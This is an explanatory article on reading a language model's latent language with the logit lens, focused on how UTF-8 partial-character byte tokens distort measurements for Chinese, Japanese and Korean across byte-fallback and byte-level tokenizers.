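# Byte-level and partial-character tokens when decoding Chinese, Japanese and Korean from intermediate layers

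## How a language is read from a model's intermediate layers, and how characters become bytes

Large language models that learned mostly from English text can still answer in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Researchers have asked which language, if any, such a model uses between reading a prompt and producing the answer. They usually convert the model's intermediate states into probabilities for pieces of text, then check which language the probable pieces belong to. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) did this with Meta's Llama 2 models in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, and later studies have built on their approach. The method is harder to apply to Chinese, Japanese and Korean because a piece can be only part of a character, such as a third of one, and can't be printed as readable text by itself.

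### From a layer to a set of probabilities

A program that comes with the model, the tokenizer, cuts text into pieces called tokens. Every token is an entry in a fixed list, the vocabulary, which has 32,000 entries in Llama 2. An entry can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or part of a character.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. The smallest Llama 2 model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector; the largest has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers. At each position in the text, a layer computes a correction from the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, then adds it to the current vector. The vector has the same number of entries at every layer. After the final layer, an output step uses the vector at the last position of the prompt to give every token in the vocabulary a probability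 of coming next.

The logit lens applies that output step early, to the vector that leaves some intermediate layer. Since the vectors have the same shape everywhere, the arithmetic works at any layer. If h_j is the hidden vector at the last position after layer j, then

p_j = softmax( U · norm(h_j) )

The normalisation, norm, removes differences in overall size. Without it, a long vector would give more extreme scores than a short one pointing in the same direction. Llama 2 divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight.

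The unembedding matrix U has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the vector by U gives each token a score, which is high when the vector points in the direction of that token's row. These scores are called logits, and the logit lens is named after them.

Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The 32,000 probabilities are all positive and add up to one. A token that scores two points higher than another is about 7.4 times as probable. A readout is the full set of probabilities for one layer at one position.

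Softmax turns any set of scores into probabilities, so even a vector unrelated to the next token produces a readout. In the largest Llama 2, Wendler and colleagues measured an entropy (how widely the probability spreads) of about 14 bits over the first 40 layers. A perfectly even spread over the vocabulary would give about 15, so the most probable token in one of those layers means very little. In the next 30 layers the entropy falls to one or two bits, but much of the vector still points in directions that hardly affect the scores. Information that the model keeps in those directions, about the context or the language it should answer in, does not show up in a readout.

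The lens also works better on some models than on others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it gave no plausible predictions for two other open model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. That paper's alternative, the tuned lens, first passes the vector through a trained correction. Wendler and colleagues decided against it because the correction is trained to match the model's final output. Their reason seems sound, since if the middle layers did favour English on the way to a Chinese answer, a tuned lens would tend to remove the evidence of it.

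*Correction: in the paragraph above, the sentence about rejecting the tuned lens contains a garbled phrase. It should read: "Wendler and colleagues decided against it because the training rewards the correction for matching the model's final output."*

### Latent language as a measured quantity

Some users translate a prompt into English, let the model work in English and translate the answer back, which can improve results. Wendler and colleagues asked whether Llama 2 does something similar within a single pass, without being told to. This is plausible because English makes up 89.7% of its training text and Chinese 0.13%. If it did, English habits of wording or emotional tone could carry over into its answers in other languages.

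One of their prompts lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" and ends with an opening quotation mark. The correct next token is 花, "flower". The researchers applied the lens at that quotation mark to get one readout per layer, and compared the probabilities of 花 and "flower" in each. The English word was more probable in the middle layers, but the Chinese word became more probable near the final layer.

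Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, use the term latent language for the language whose tokens receive the most probability in the readouts of intermediate layers. This is a narrower measurement than the word "think" in the title suggests. Wendler and colleagues interpret their result as evidence of concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, not of a literal translation step. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, studied models that write out their reasoning before answering, and found that predictions develop through the layers in much the same way across languages, broadly in line with English.

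To compare whole languages and not just two words, a researcher can add up probabilities:

mass_j(L) = the sum of p_j(t) over all tokens t assigned to language L

This is the language mass of L at layer j. To compute it, a person must first decide which tokens count as L, and some tokens fit more than one language. The token "an" occurs in English, French and German, and 山, "mountain", could be Chinese or Japanese because the two languages share many Han characters. Wendler and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing words that clearly belong to one language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), which applies the lens to the first token of a model's written reasoning, could not separate Japanese tokens from Chinese ones and so compares only English with non-English.

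Digits and punctuation don't belong to any particular language, so the probabilities assigned to the languages don't have to add up to one. In Chinese, Japanese and Korean, the remainder can also include tokens for parts of characters.

### One character, three bytes

Computers store text as bytes, each made of eight bits and able to take 256 values. The Unicode standard gives every character a number, its code point, and UTF-8 is the most common way to write that number as bytes. The 128 characters of ASCII, which include the unaccented Latin letters and the digits, take one byte each. Other characters take two to four. Japanese kana, Korean syllable blocks and all but the rarer Han characters take three.

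The code point of 花 is U+82B1. The digits after the plus sign are hexadecimal, and each stands for four bits, so 82B1 is 1000 0010 1011 0001. A three-byte character in UTF-8 has the form 1110zzzz 10yyyyyy 10xxxxxx, where the letters mark free places. There are sixteen of them, and UTF-8 fills them from left to right:

| Byte | Marker bits | Bits from the code point | Whole byte | Hexadecimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
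| First | 1110 | 1000 | 11101000 | E8 |
| Second | 10 | 001010 | 10001010 | 8A |
| Third | 10 | 110001 | 10110001 | B1 |

The first byte, E8, is the lead byte. Its opening bits, 1110, indicate a three-byte character. The other two are continuation bytes, which always begin with the bits 10 and therefore lie between 80 and BF. In a three-byte character, the first hexadecimal digit of the code point is also the second digit of the lead byte (the 8 in 82B1 and in E8). The bits of the other three digits are split across the two continuation bytes.

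Neither E8 nor 8A B1 is valid text on its own. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) points out that no sequence made up only of continuation bytes, or only of lead bytes like E8, can ever be valid. Software commonly prints such a fragment as the replacement character, U+FFFD, so E8, E5 and 8A all look the same when a readout is converted to text. The token's number in the vocabulary still identifies it, so a careful analysis uses the stored bytes rather than the printed text.

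### Two families of tokenizer

A vocabulary built from whole characters needs thousands of entries for acceptable coverage, and it still cannot represent the characters it lacks. Bytes solve both problems, because 256 entries can encode any text. Designers use bytes in two ways.

A byte-fallback tokenizer has tokens for whole characters or strings of them, and uses single-byte tokens for characters missing from its vocabulary. Firestone and colleagues give the example of an Old Church Slavonic word containing ꙮ, a letter found in a single fifteenth-century manuscript. The tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 keeps the word's common letters whole and encodes ꙮ as three byte tokens, EA, 99 and AE. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) noted that Llama 2 also represents many Japanese kanji this way, though they are less rare than ꙮ. To get clearer results in one experiment,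 they switched to Swallow, a version of Llama 2 with further training in Japanese and a vocabulary of 43,176 tokens.

A byte-level tokenizer builds every token from bytes. Its builders typically start with the 256 single bytes and repeatedly merge the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, regardless of where characters begin and end. For 花 (E8 8A B1), they might merge E8 with 8A first and add B1 later, or never. Even if 花 gets its own token, the fragment E8 8A normally stays in the vocabulary. A merge can also join the end of one character to the start of the next.

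A byte-level vocabulary splits only some characters. In examples from Firestone and colleagues, an OpenAI vocabulary splits the Devanagari letter अ into a two-byte token, E0 A4, and a one-byte token, 85. The vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen3 model keeps every Cyrillic letter in a Serbian phrase whole.

Their classification of well-known models includes the following:

| Family | Models |
|---|---|
| Byte-fallback | Llama 1 and 2; Mistral and Mixtral; Gemma 1, 2 and 3; Phi-3 |
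| Byte-level | Llama 3; Qwen, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3; OpenAI's models since GPT-2; OLMo 1 and 2; Phi-1, 1.5, 2 and 4; Cohere R and R+ |

With byte fallback, every partial-character token is a single byte, usually listed in the vocabulary by its hexadecimal value, such as 0xE5. With a byte-level tokenizer, these tokens can be longer, and some contain a complete character along with part of another. A rule for counting partial-character tokens in a lens's output that was written for Llama 2, which uses byte fallback, may therefore miss most of them in Llama 3, which uses a byte-level tokenizer.

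The evidence is less complete for the open models of 2026. Keras' *Gemma4Tokenizer* documentation says that Gemma 4's tokenizer is based on SentencePiece. SentencePiece requires its tokens to be valid UTF-8 by default, and according to Firestone and colleagues, byte fallback is the only way it can handle missing characters. Gemma 4 therefore very probably uses byte fallback, as its predecessors do. Facebook Research gives its vocabulary as 262,144 tokens, far more than Llama 2's, which leaves more room for whole Han characters.

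Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) names two of the year's other large releases, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8, the second then available only in preview. Qwen3.8 is likely to be byte-level, as the earlier Qwen models are, but tokenizers can change within a model family, as Llama's did between its second and third generations. Kimi does not appear in the 2025 classification. Inspecting the vocabulary can resolve such cases, because a token of two or more bytes that is not valid UTF-8 means that the tokenizer is byte-level.

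### A readout that begins with 0xE5

In one prompt from the 2025 study by Zhong and colleagues, the model has to translate French "préparation" into Chinese. The expected answer is 准备, and 0xE5 is among the most probable tokens in the readouts. It is the first of the three UTF-8 bytes that encode 准 (U+51C6), which are E5 87 86.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a readout assigns a probability of 0.45 to 0xE5 and 0.30 to the English fragment "prepar", with the rest spread over tokens of no clear language. A researcher who counts only whole characters as Chinese finds a Chinese probability of zero and reports English as the latent language. Another, who knows the expected answer and counts 0xE5 as Chinese, reports Chinese from the same readout. But the byte fixes only four of the sixteen bits in the code point, and it is also the first byte of 学 ("study"), which is written the same way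 in Chinese and Japanese.

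## What a partial-character token reveals and what it hides

The characters 准 and 学 both begin with the byte 0xE5 because Unicode lists them within a few thousand places of each other. A readout with that byte near the top therefore leaves a few thousand candidates for the next character. Other partial-character tokens leave a few dozen, and some carry almost no information about the language.

### Bytes, beginnings and tokens that cross a boundary

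Only 115 of the 256 byte tokens in Llama 2's byte-fallback vocabulary can encode part of a non-ASCII character. Of these, 51 are lead bytes and 64 are continuation bytes. The other 141 consist of 128 ASCII bytes and 13 bytes that cannot occur in UTF-8, so a rule that treats every byte token as a sign of non-English text would wrongly include them. Many of the ASCII byte tokens are also redundant, as Land and Bartolo pointed out in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024). For example, the letter A already has an ordinary token, so the tokenizer never needs the byte token 0x41.

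Byte-level tokenizers produce a wider variety of partial-character tokens. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, sorted these tokens by which end is incomplete. A prefix ends in the middle of a character, such as after E8 8A, the first two bytes of 花. A suffix begins with bytes left over from the previous character. One of their examples, from Qwen2.5, is the suffix 9F E8 83 BD, a leftover continuation byte followed by the whole character 能 ("can"). In the string サーミ能, the tokenizer splits ミ (E3 83 9F), so one token is サー plus E3 83 and the next is 9F plus 能.

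The token 9F 能 probably comes from ordinary words. Chinese 功能 and Japanese 機能 both mean "function", and 功 (E5 8A 9F) and 機 (E6 A9 9F) end in the same byte. The sequence 9F 能 is therefore common in both languages, and the merging procedure joins frequent neighbours. A researcher would count this token when searching for complete Han characters but lose it when discarding all invalid UTF-8.

Jang and colleagues counted the partial-character tokens in five vocabularies, and also the pairs of them that combine into valid text:

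| Model | Vocabulary | Partial-character tokens | Share of vocabulary | Valid pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 128,000 | 1,224 | 1.0% | 71,000 |
| Qwen2.5 | 151,000 | 1,320 | 0.9% | 39,000 |
| EXAONE 3.0 (Korean-English) | 102,000 | 1,222 | 1.2% | 36,000 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 131,000 | 1,307 | 1.0% | 135,000 |
| Command-R | 255,000 | 2,956 | 1.2% | 1,479,000 |

The counts may include single-byte tokens, which would add at most 128 to each. They also cover every script that needs more than one byte per character, so they overstate the number of Chinese, Japanese and Korean fragments. All 100 Command-R pairs that Jang and colleagues tested contained Hebrew. Land and Bartolo traced several of that model's fragments to the English flag emoji, which ends in a string of invisible characters.

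A count of vocabulary entries also doesn't show how often the tokenizer uses them. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) defines two rates that measure this on a body of text. The character split rate is the share of multi-byte characters whose bytes fall into more than one token. The boundary-crossing rate is the share of tokens that contain bytes from more than one character and leave at least one of those characters incomplete. Llama 2's boundary-crossing rate must be zero however many characters it splits, because it splits them into single bytes, and a single byte can't belong to two characters.

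### What the first bytes narrow down

After the lead byte of a three-byte character, each of the two continuation bytes can take 64 values, so 64 × 64 = 4,096 code points normally remain. As a rule of thumb, Moon, Hiraoka and Okazaki (2025), in *Bit-level BPE*, assign E4 to E9 to Han characters and EA to ED to Korean. The Unicode blocks behind that rule contain some exceptions:

| Lead byte | Code points | Characters that begin with it |
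|---|---|---|
| E3 | U+3000 to U+3FFF | East Asian punctuation, kana, single Korean letters, about 3,000 rare Han characters |
| E4 | U+4000 to U+4FFF | Han characters, most of them rare; 64 hexagram symbols from the *I Ching* |
| E5 to E9 | U+5000 to U+9FFF | Han characters only |
| EA | U+A000 to U+AFFF | Yi, some Cyrillic and several other scripts; Korean syllables from U+AC00 |
| EB, EC | U+B000 to U+CFFF | Korean syllables only |
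| ED | U+D000 to U+D7FF | Korean syllables and some old Korean letters |

EB and EC are the strongest single-byte evidence of a language, because every character that begins with either is a syllable of Hangul, the Korean script. ED is nearly as good, though UTF-8 allows only half the usual second bytes after it, leaving 2,048 code points instead of 4,096. EA is weaker, since only 1,024 of its code points are Korean syllables. It also begins characters in the Yi script of south-western China and rare Cyrillic letters such as ꙮ. Korean is far more common than any of these, so EA in a readout still points to Korean unless the prompt is unusual.

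E3 is easy to misread as a sign of Japanese, because most of the characters that begin with it in everyday text are kana. But the full stop 。 (E3 80 82), which Chinese and Japanese share, also begins with E3, as does the Korean letter ㅋ (E3 85 8B), which people type for laughter. The second byte usually resolves the ambiguity. Characters that begin with E3 80 are punctuation and related symbols, while all those that begin with E3 81 are hiragana and therefore Japanese. Some Chinese punctuation is outside the E3 80 range, such as the wide comma ，, which begins with EF.

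The lead bytes E4 to E9 identify the script but not the language. Shared characters such as 学 have the same bytes in Chinese and Japanese. Where the two languages write a character differently, the forms are often close together in Unicode. For example, "examine" is 检 (E6 A3 80) in simplified Chinese and 検 (E6 A4 9C) in Japanese.

The first two bytes of a character fix ten of the sixteen bits and leave 64 possible code points, but even these two bytes may not distinguish Chinese from Japanese. The 64 code points that begin with E5 87 include 准 and the common character 出 ("go out"), which both languages use, as well as 击 ("strike"), a simplified Chinese form, and 凧 ("kite"), which Japanese writers invented. No byte value in any of the three positions occurs in Chinese characters but not in kanji.

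If a researcher expects 准 and finds its lead byte, 0xE5, the match is good evidence for a Han character but much weaker evidence for 准 itself. Of the 20,992 code points in the main Han block, 4,096 begin with 0xE5, so a character drawn at random from the block would match nearly one time in five. Common characters are not spread evenly over the block, so the true rate depends on which character the researcher expects.

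Continuation bytes are the least informative because every non-ASCII script uses the same 64. The byte 9F ends ミ, 功 and 機, as well as the Devanagari letter ट (E0 A4 9F), the Russian П (D0 9F) and the German ß (C3 9F). A researcher who assigns 9F to any one language without knowing the bytes before it is guessing.

Jang and colleagues expected models to have trouble for the same reason. The characters that a stray byte can complete may have little meaning in common, so a model has to rely heavily on the neighbouring tokens. To test this, they joined prefixes and suffixes from different scripts into valid but very unlikely strings, such as ट能, and used four differently worded prompts to ask each model to repeat them. A string counted as a failure only if the model got it wrong with all four prompts.

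Llama 3.1 failed on 48 of 100 such strings, and on none of 100 comparison strings made of complete tokens that had received about as much training. For Qwen2.5 the figures were 33 and none. When the researchers cut the same strings at character boundaries instead, the failure rate fell to 5% for Llama 3.1 and 12% for Qwen2.5, but rose from 49% to 55% for Command-R. The experiment tested tokens that a model reads, whereas a lens scores tokens that the model might write, so the results support context dependence but don't measure it in a lens readout.

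### Why one readout cannot finish the character

A tempting way to recover the missing bytes is to look for them among the other probable tokens of the same readout. They are not there, because a readout covers one step of writing and a split character takes several. With byte tokens, the probability that a model writes 准 is a product:

P(准) = P(E5) × P(87 | E5) × P(86 | E5 87)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second factor is the probability of 87 once E5 is in the text. A readout taken before the character estimates only the first factor, P(E5). Its entry for 87 is the probability that 87 comes immediately next. After an opening quotation mark no character is unfinished, so a continuation byte there would make the text invalid. A model that is about to write 准 should give 87 almost no probability at this position and nearly all the probability one position later.

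Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model is about to write one of three characters:

| Character | Probability | First byte | Second byte | Third byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 花 | 0.4 | E8 | 8A | B1 |
| 准 | 0.3 | E5 | 87 | 86 |
| 学 | 0.3 | E5 | AD | A6 |

The most probable first byte is E5, with probability 0.6, although the most probable character begins with E8. The most probable second and third bytes are 8A and B1, each with probability 0.4. The sequence E5 8A B1 encodes 励 ("encourage"), which the model has no chance of writing. Choosing the most probable byte for each position separately ignores how later bytes depend on earlier ones. A single readout doesn't allow even this method, because it has no information about which second and third bytes are likely.

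Assembling a character from the top few byte tokens of one readout is therefore invalid, even when the result looks right. The order of the bytes would also be a guess. For example, E5 87 86 encodes 准, but swapping the last two bytes gives 冇, a Cantonese word for "not have".

With a byte-level tokenizer, the tokens needed to complete a character depend on how much of it the first token covers. If the character is E5 87 86 and the first token is E5 87, only 86 is missing. If the first token is E5, the rest could come as two single-byte tokens, or as one token 87 86 if the vocabulary has it. Two tokens in a readout that fit together are weak evidence of a character, because Llama 3.1's 1,224 fragments form about 71,000 valid pairs.

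*One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same dependence in a version of Qwen3.8-27B converted to read and write single bytes. This model generates each Chinese character in the main block as three separate bytes. Once the lead byte is in place, the continuation bytes are nearly deterministic. However, sampling occasionally picks a different continuation byte, which produces either another valid character with the same lead byte or an invalid sequence.

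Whether a continuation byte is valid depends on the token before it, so the researchers added a filter that allows continuation bytes only after a lead byte. An early version lagged by one token. Just after the model wrote a lead byte, the filter still treated the text as being at a character boundary and blocked every continuation byte. The output was almost entirely replacement characters, with no complete Chinese characters, and for a time the researchers believed that the model had not learned to encode Chinese. After they corrected the timing, all of its output was valid.

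To get the later factors, a researcher has to add E5 to the prompt and run the model again, once for each further piece.

### The replacement sign in lens plots

Lens plots usually print the most probable token at each layer as text, so they often contain replacement signs. Firestone and colleagues proved why this is unavoidable when a program decodes tokens one at a time. Going from characters to bytes works piecewise: encoding two strings separately and joining the results gives the same bytes as encoding the joined string. Going from bytes to characters does not, because in general

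decode(a followed by b) ≠ decode(a) followed by decode(b)

If a decoder processes two pieces of a byte sequence separately, it splits any character that runs across the boundary between them. For example, E8 8A and B1 together encode 花, but neither piece is valid UTF-8 on its own. The decoder can then stop with an error, drop the bytes or substitute the replacement character, and in each case the printed text no longer contains the original bytes.

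Firestone and colleagues describe the same problem in several programs that display a model's answer while it is still being written. The programs produced garbled text, and their developers fixed this by holding back unfinished bytes until later tokens completed the character. A lens plot can't use this fix because the tokens in one readout are alternatives for the same place in the text and don't follow one another.

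In a row of replacement characters, one could be the start of a Han character, another the start of a Korean syllable and a third part of an emoji. The replacement character also has its own code point and bytes (EF BF BD), so a vocabulary can contain it as an ordinary token. Such a row alone therefore doesn't justify labeling the output either "noise" or "Chinese".

Some plots avoid the replacement character (�) by printing the strings stored in the vocabulary file, but these can mislead in a different way. GPT-2 introduced a scheme that stores each byte as a printable character, and Qwen and many other byte-level models still use it. The lead bytes E4 to E9 become ä, å, æ, ç, è and é, so a program that identifies scripts from these strings would classify the usual lead bytes of Chinese as Latin letters. It could even report German or French in a layer where the model is starting a Chinese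 word.

### How often the tokens occur in training

A partial-character token's chance of appearing in a readout depends partly on how often it was the correct next token in training. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026), Zhang, Tong and colleagues estimated this frequency for the original Qwen3.8. They ran the tokenizer on 540 megabytes of public text in 33 languages, because Alibaba has not published the training data, and weighted the results by six possible mixtures of English, Chinese, code and other material.

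Single-byte tokens made up about a fifth of all tokens, but nearly all of these were ASCII, mainly digits and punctuation. Bytes from 0x80 to 0xFF accounted for 0.15% to 0.27% in five of the mixtures. In the sixth, which gave a tenth of the data to less common languages, the figure was 0.66%. The authors repeated the count with the tokenizers of two other recent models:

| Text | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
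|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese web pages | 0.44% | 0.79% | 2.16% |
| Japanese | 0.29% | 0.36% | 2.36% |
| Korean | 1.30% | 1.95% | 3.47% |

In the Chinese text, 82% to 86% of Qwen3.8's cases came from rare characters in the main Han block, such as 讷 and 厝. In Korean, 71% came from syllables without a token of their own, some of which are common, such as 피, 타 and 플. Emoji accounted for 25% of the cases in one collection of chat logs.

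These figures count only single-byte tokens, and the longer fragments they omit seem to matter. Continuation bytes made up 88% of the non-ASCII byte tokens, and lead bytes of three-byte characters only 4.3%. If Qwen3.8 usually split a character into three separate bytes, there would be two continuation bytes for each lead byte. There are about twenty, probably because most split characters begin with a two-byte token, which the study did not count, and end with a single byte.

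A lens on Qwen3.8 should show a token for the first two bytes of a character more often than one for a single byte such as 0xE5. MiniMax's tokenizer never produced 0xE6 or 0xE7 as a separate token in the sample, so a researcher who looks for those bytes as signs of Chinese in that model will probably not find them.

Llama 2, by contrast, often uses byte tokens for these languages. Moon and colleagues applied its tokenizer to three collections of translated sentences, and byte tokens made up 48.8% of all tokens in the English-Chinese collection, 23.4% in the English-Japanese one and 52% in the Japanese-Korean one. The first two figures include the English sentences, which need hardly any byte tokens, so the shares within the Chinese and Japanese text must be higher. Llama 2 has only 115 usable byte tokens of this kind, about 0.4% of its vocabulary, so a small set of byte tokens can account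 for a large share of the tokens in a text.

The same byte token means different things in Llama 2 and Qwen3.8. In Llama 2, 0xE5 is a normal first token for a Chinese word. In Qwen3.8, 99.4% of the Chinese characters in text are encoded without single-byte tokens, according to *One Byte, One Token*, so a byte token is a sign of an unusual character. If the expected answer begins with a common character, the token to look for is usually that character or a longer string that starts with it.

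Although these bytes are rare, a typical non-ASCII byte would have occurred about 700 million times in Qwen3.8's training if that training used 36 trillion tokens, the figure that Alibaba reported for Qwen3. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these bytes mainly as parts of uncommon characters, because common characters have their own tokens.

### Thirteen bytes that never occur

Some byte tokens never appear in training because valid UTF-8 text never contains their bytes. C0 and C1 could only introduce two-byte versions of ASCII characters, which UTF-8 forbids because one byte is enough. F5 to FF would introduce code points beyond the end of Unicode, or sequences longer than four bytes. Many vocabularies still include these thirteen bytes because their designers added all 256.

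Zhang and colleagues checked these thirteen bytes in the weights of four models: the three above (using the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8) and Qwen3.5-9B. Each row of a model's input matrix is a vector for one token, and training usually increases the vector's length. In Qwen3.8-27B, the length is about 0.23 for rows that no token uses, 0.93 for a typical ordinary token and 1.07 for the non-ASCII bytes that occurred in the sample. In all four models, these thirteen were the only non-ASCII bytes whose rows showed no sign of training.

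The logit lens uses the output matrix, which training changes even for tokens that are never the correct answer. Each training step lowers the scores of all the incorrect tokens, so these tokens are only ever pushed down. Land and Bartolo explain that the push is nearly the same for all of them, so their rows end up pointing in a similar direction. They suggest that the model keeps a matching constant component in its hidden vector, which lets it give all of these tokens very low scores at once.

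If that is right, the suppression depends on a component that may not yet be at full strength in an intermediate vector, so the lens could give the thirteen bytes more probability than the final layer does. This is an inference from how training works, and neither study tested it with a lens.

The effect is probably small in most readouts. Thirteen of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would receive 0.04% of the probability if it were spread evenly. The effect would matter mainly when one of the thirteen reaches the top of the list, or when a researcher counts every byte above 0x7F as non-English. These tokens can be left out of the language mass without losing anything, since none of them can be part of a character in any language.

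Byte-level vocabularies may contain more tokens with the same problem. If a longer token nearly always replaces a fragment left over from merging, the fragment gets little training. Land and Bartolo think this explains many of the poorly trained partial-character tokens in such vocabularies. Unlike the thirteen bytes, these fragments belong to real characters, so a researcher can't remove them with a fixed list and has to check each model's weights.

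## Adding up every token a word can start with

A researcher who knows which word a model should write next can list the tokens that could begin that word in each language and add up their probabilities, without sorting the whole vocabulary by language. Wendler and colleagues used this method in their study of Llama 2, and several later studies reuse their rule or their words. Their list for 花 includes a byte token, 0xE8.

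### Three tasks and 139 Chinese words

The study covers Llama 2 in all three of its sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters in 32, 40 and 80 layers.

The translation task, which includes the "fleur" prompt, also uses German and Russian source words. The repetition task keeps the same layout but puts the same Chinese word on both sides, so the model only has to copy it. In the cloze task, the model fills a gap in a sentence, such as one about something that people give as a gift and find in gardens. GPT-4 wrote these sentences in English, and the researchers translated them with DeepL.

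To choose the words, they searched Llama 2's vocabulary for Chinese words that are a single token and have a single-token English translation. They ended up with 139, mostly nouns. For each pair, one entry of the readout gives the probability of the Chinese word and another gives the probability of the English word. They then translated the words into German, French and Russian, and dropped translations that begin with the same token as the English word, such as French "photographier", which shares "photo" with "photograph". They also dropped words that DeepL had translated inconsistently. This left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

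The selection separates Chinese from English but not from Japanese. The study's examples include 山, 雪 ("snow") and 花, which are also everyday Japanese words. Only the label 中文 ("Chinese") in the prompt shows which language the answer should be in.

### English first, then Chinese

In the translation and cloze tasks, all three model sizes showed a similar pattern. Neither the Chinese word nor its English counterpart had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined, while the Chinese word's rose slowly. The Chinese word's probability then overtook the English word's and jumped in the last five layers. A separate run on Mistral-7B gave similar results.

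For translation into Chinese by the 70-billion-parameter model, Wendler and colleagues distinguish three phases:

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | More probable word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to about 30% | Chinese |

Token energy measures how closely the hidden vector lines up with the rows of the unembedding matrix. To compute it, the researchers square the cosine of the angle between the vector and each row, then average the results. They divide that average by the same average for pairs of rows and take the square root. At 100%, the vector would line up with the rows as closely as the rows typically line up with one another.

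The researchers propose that the model assembles the input in the first phase, for instance by joining the pieces of a word. In the second, it holds the concept, which is still closest to English. In the third, it turns the concept into a token of the target language and discards what it no longer needs, which would explain why token energy rises just as Chinese replaces English.

They also drew a map that places a token close to a vector if the lens gives that token a high probability. For translation from German, the English answers formed one cluster and the Chinese answers another, and the vectors passed through the English cluster first. The researchers suggest that a vector near a cluster raises the probability of tokens across the whole language, as well as that of the right word. If so, a vector in the last layers may also raise the probability of the lead bytes of Chinese characters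 unrelated to the answer.

### The rule and its byte

For a one-token word, the main text simply uses the probability of that token. The appendix has a more general rule for words that a model can write in several ways:

P(language) = the sum of P(t) over all tokens t in Start(w)

Here w is the expected word in that language, and Start(w) is the set of tokens that could come first in it. To find them, Wendler and colleagues searched the vocabulary for every prefix of the word, with and without a leading space. For Chinese and Russian they also considered the word's UTF-8 bytes. The bytes of 花 are E8 8A B1, so the two sides are

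P(Chinese) = P(花) + P(0xE8)

P(English) = P("f") + P("fl") + P("flow") + …

The dots stand for the remaining prefixes, including those with a leading space. The sum leaves out the bytes 8A and B1 because neither can come first. At least one copy of the appendix has B4 in place of 8A. E8 B4 B1 is a different character, 贱 ("lowly"), but the error doesn't change the sum, which uses only the first byte.

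This sum includes far fewer tokens than the language mass of Chinese, which would include every Chinese token. If a layer gives a probability of 0.6 to 草 ("grass") and none to 花 or 0xE8, the rule gives Chinese a probability of zero, although most of the readout is Chinese.

### Both sides come out too high

The rule gives an upper limit on the probability of the expected word, because it counts the first token's full probability regardless of what follows. The byte 0xE8 begins 花 only if 8A and B1 come next, and "f" begins "flower" only if "lower" comes next.

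*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) describes how to calculate the exact probability of a single character. The method adds up the probabilities of every sequence of tokens that starts with the character. The number of sequences stays small because a UTF-8 character has at most four bytes.

An invented readout shows how far the two methods can differ. The third column is the chance that the rest of the expected word follows the token:

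| Token | Probability | Chance that the rest follows | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 花 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0xE8 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| "flow" | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| "fl" | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| "f" | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The rule gives 0.14 for Chinese and 0.46 for English, while the exact figures are 0.042 and 0.31. It overestimates Chinese by a factor of more than three and English by a factor of about 1.5. The byte 0xE8 causes most of this difference because it also begins more than 4,000 other characters.

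For a word like 花, the real error is probably smaller. Since 花 has its own token in Llama 2, 0xE8 was never its correct first token in training, and a well-trained final layer should give 0xE8 almost no probability where 花 comes next. Intermediate layers may give it more, but that probability is evidence for some other character, or for Chinese in general. Adding it to the total for 花 is therefore a mistake when measuring that word, though reasonable when measuring the language.

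In the middle layers, the byte can only raise the Chinese total, so it can't explain why English leads there. The short English prefixes could in principle explain it, because French "fleur" also begins with "f" and "fl", so a vector that still favoured the French word would raise the English total. The filter for shared first tokens doesn't prevent this, because it applied only to the language of the answer. The researchers used 118 French words as sources for translation into Chinese, but only 57 as answers in the opposite direction.

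Wendler and colleagues' results suggest that this effect was small. They left the input language out of their translation plots because its probability was zero throughout. If they counted French with the same rule, the tokens "f" and "fl" can't have received much probability, so English's lead must come from longer tokens.

### Words that have to begin with a byte

Choosing one-token words keeps the byte problem small, but it excludes the characters where the problem is worst. Llama 2's tokenizer often encodes Han characters as bytes, yet none of the study's 139 words needs a byte token.

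For example, if a vocabulary has no token for 准, the Chinese side of the rule for 准备 reduces to P(0xE5), which doesn't show whether the model has found the right word.

Leaving the byte out is no better, because Chinese then has a probability of zero in every layer, including the last one, where the model may be answering correctly. This error is easier to notice than overcounting, though. If the model gives the right answer but the curve for that answer stays near zero in the final layer, the list of starting tokens is incomplete. When a byte is overcounted, the curve still ends where it should, so the final layer doesn't reveal the error.

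For Chinese and Japanese, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the probability of whole sequences of tokens rather than of a single token, partly because so many words need several tokens.

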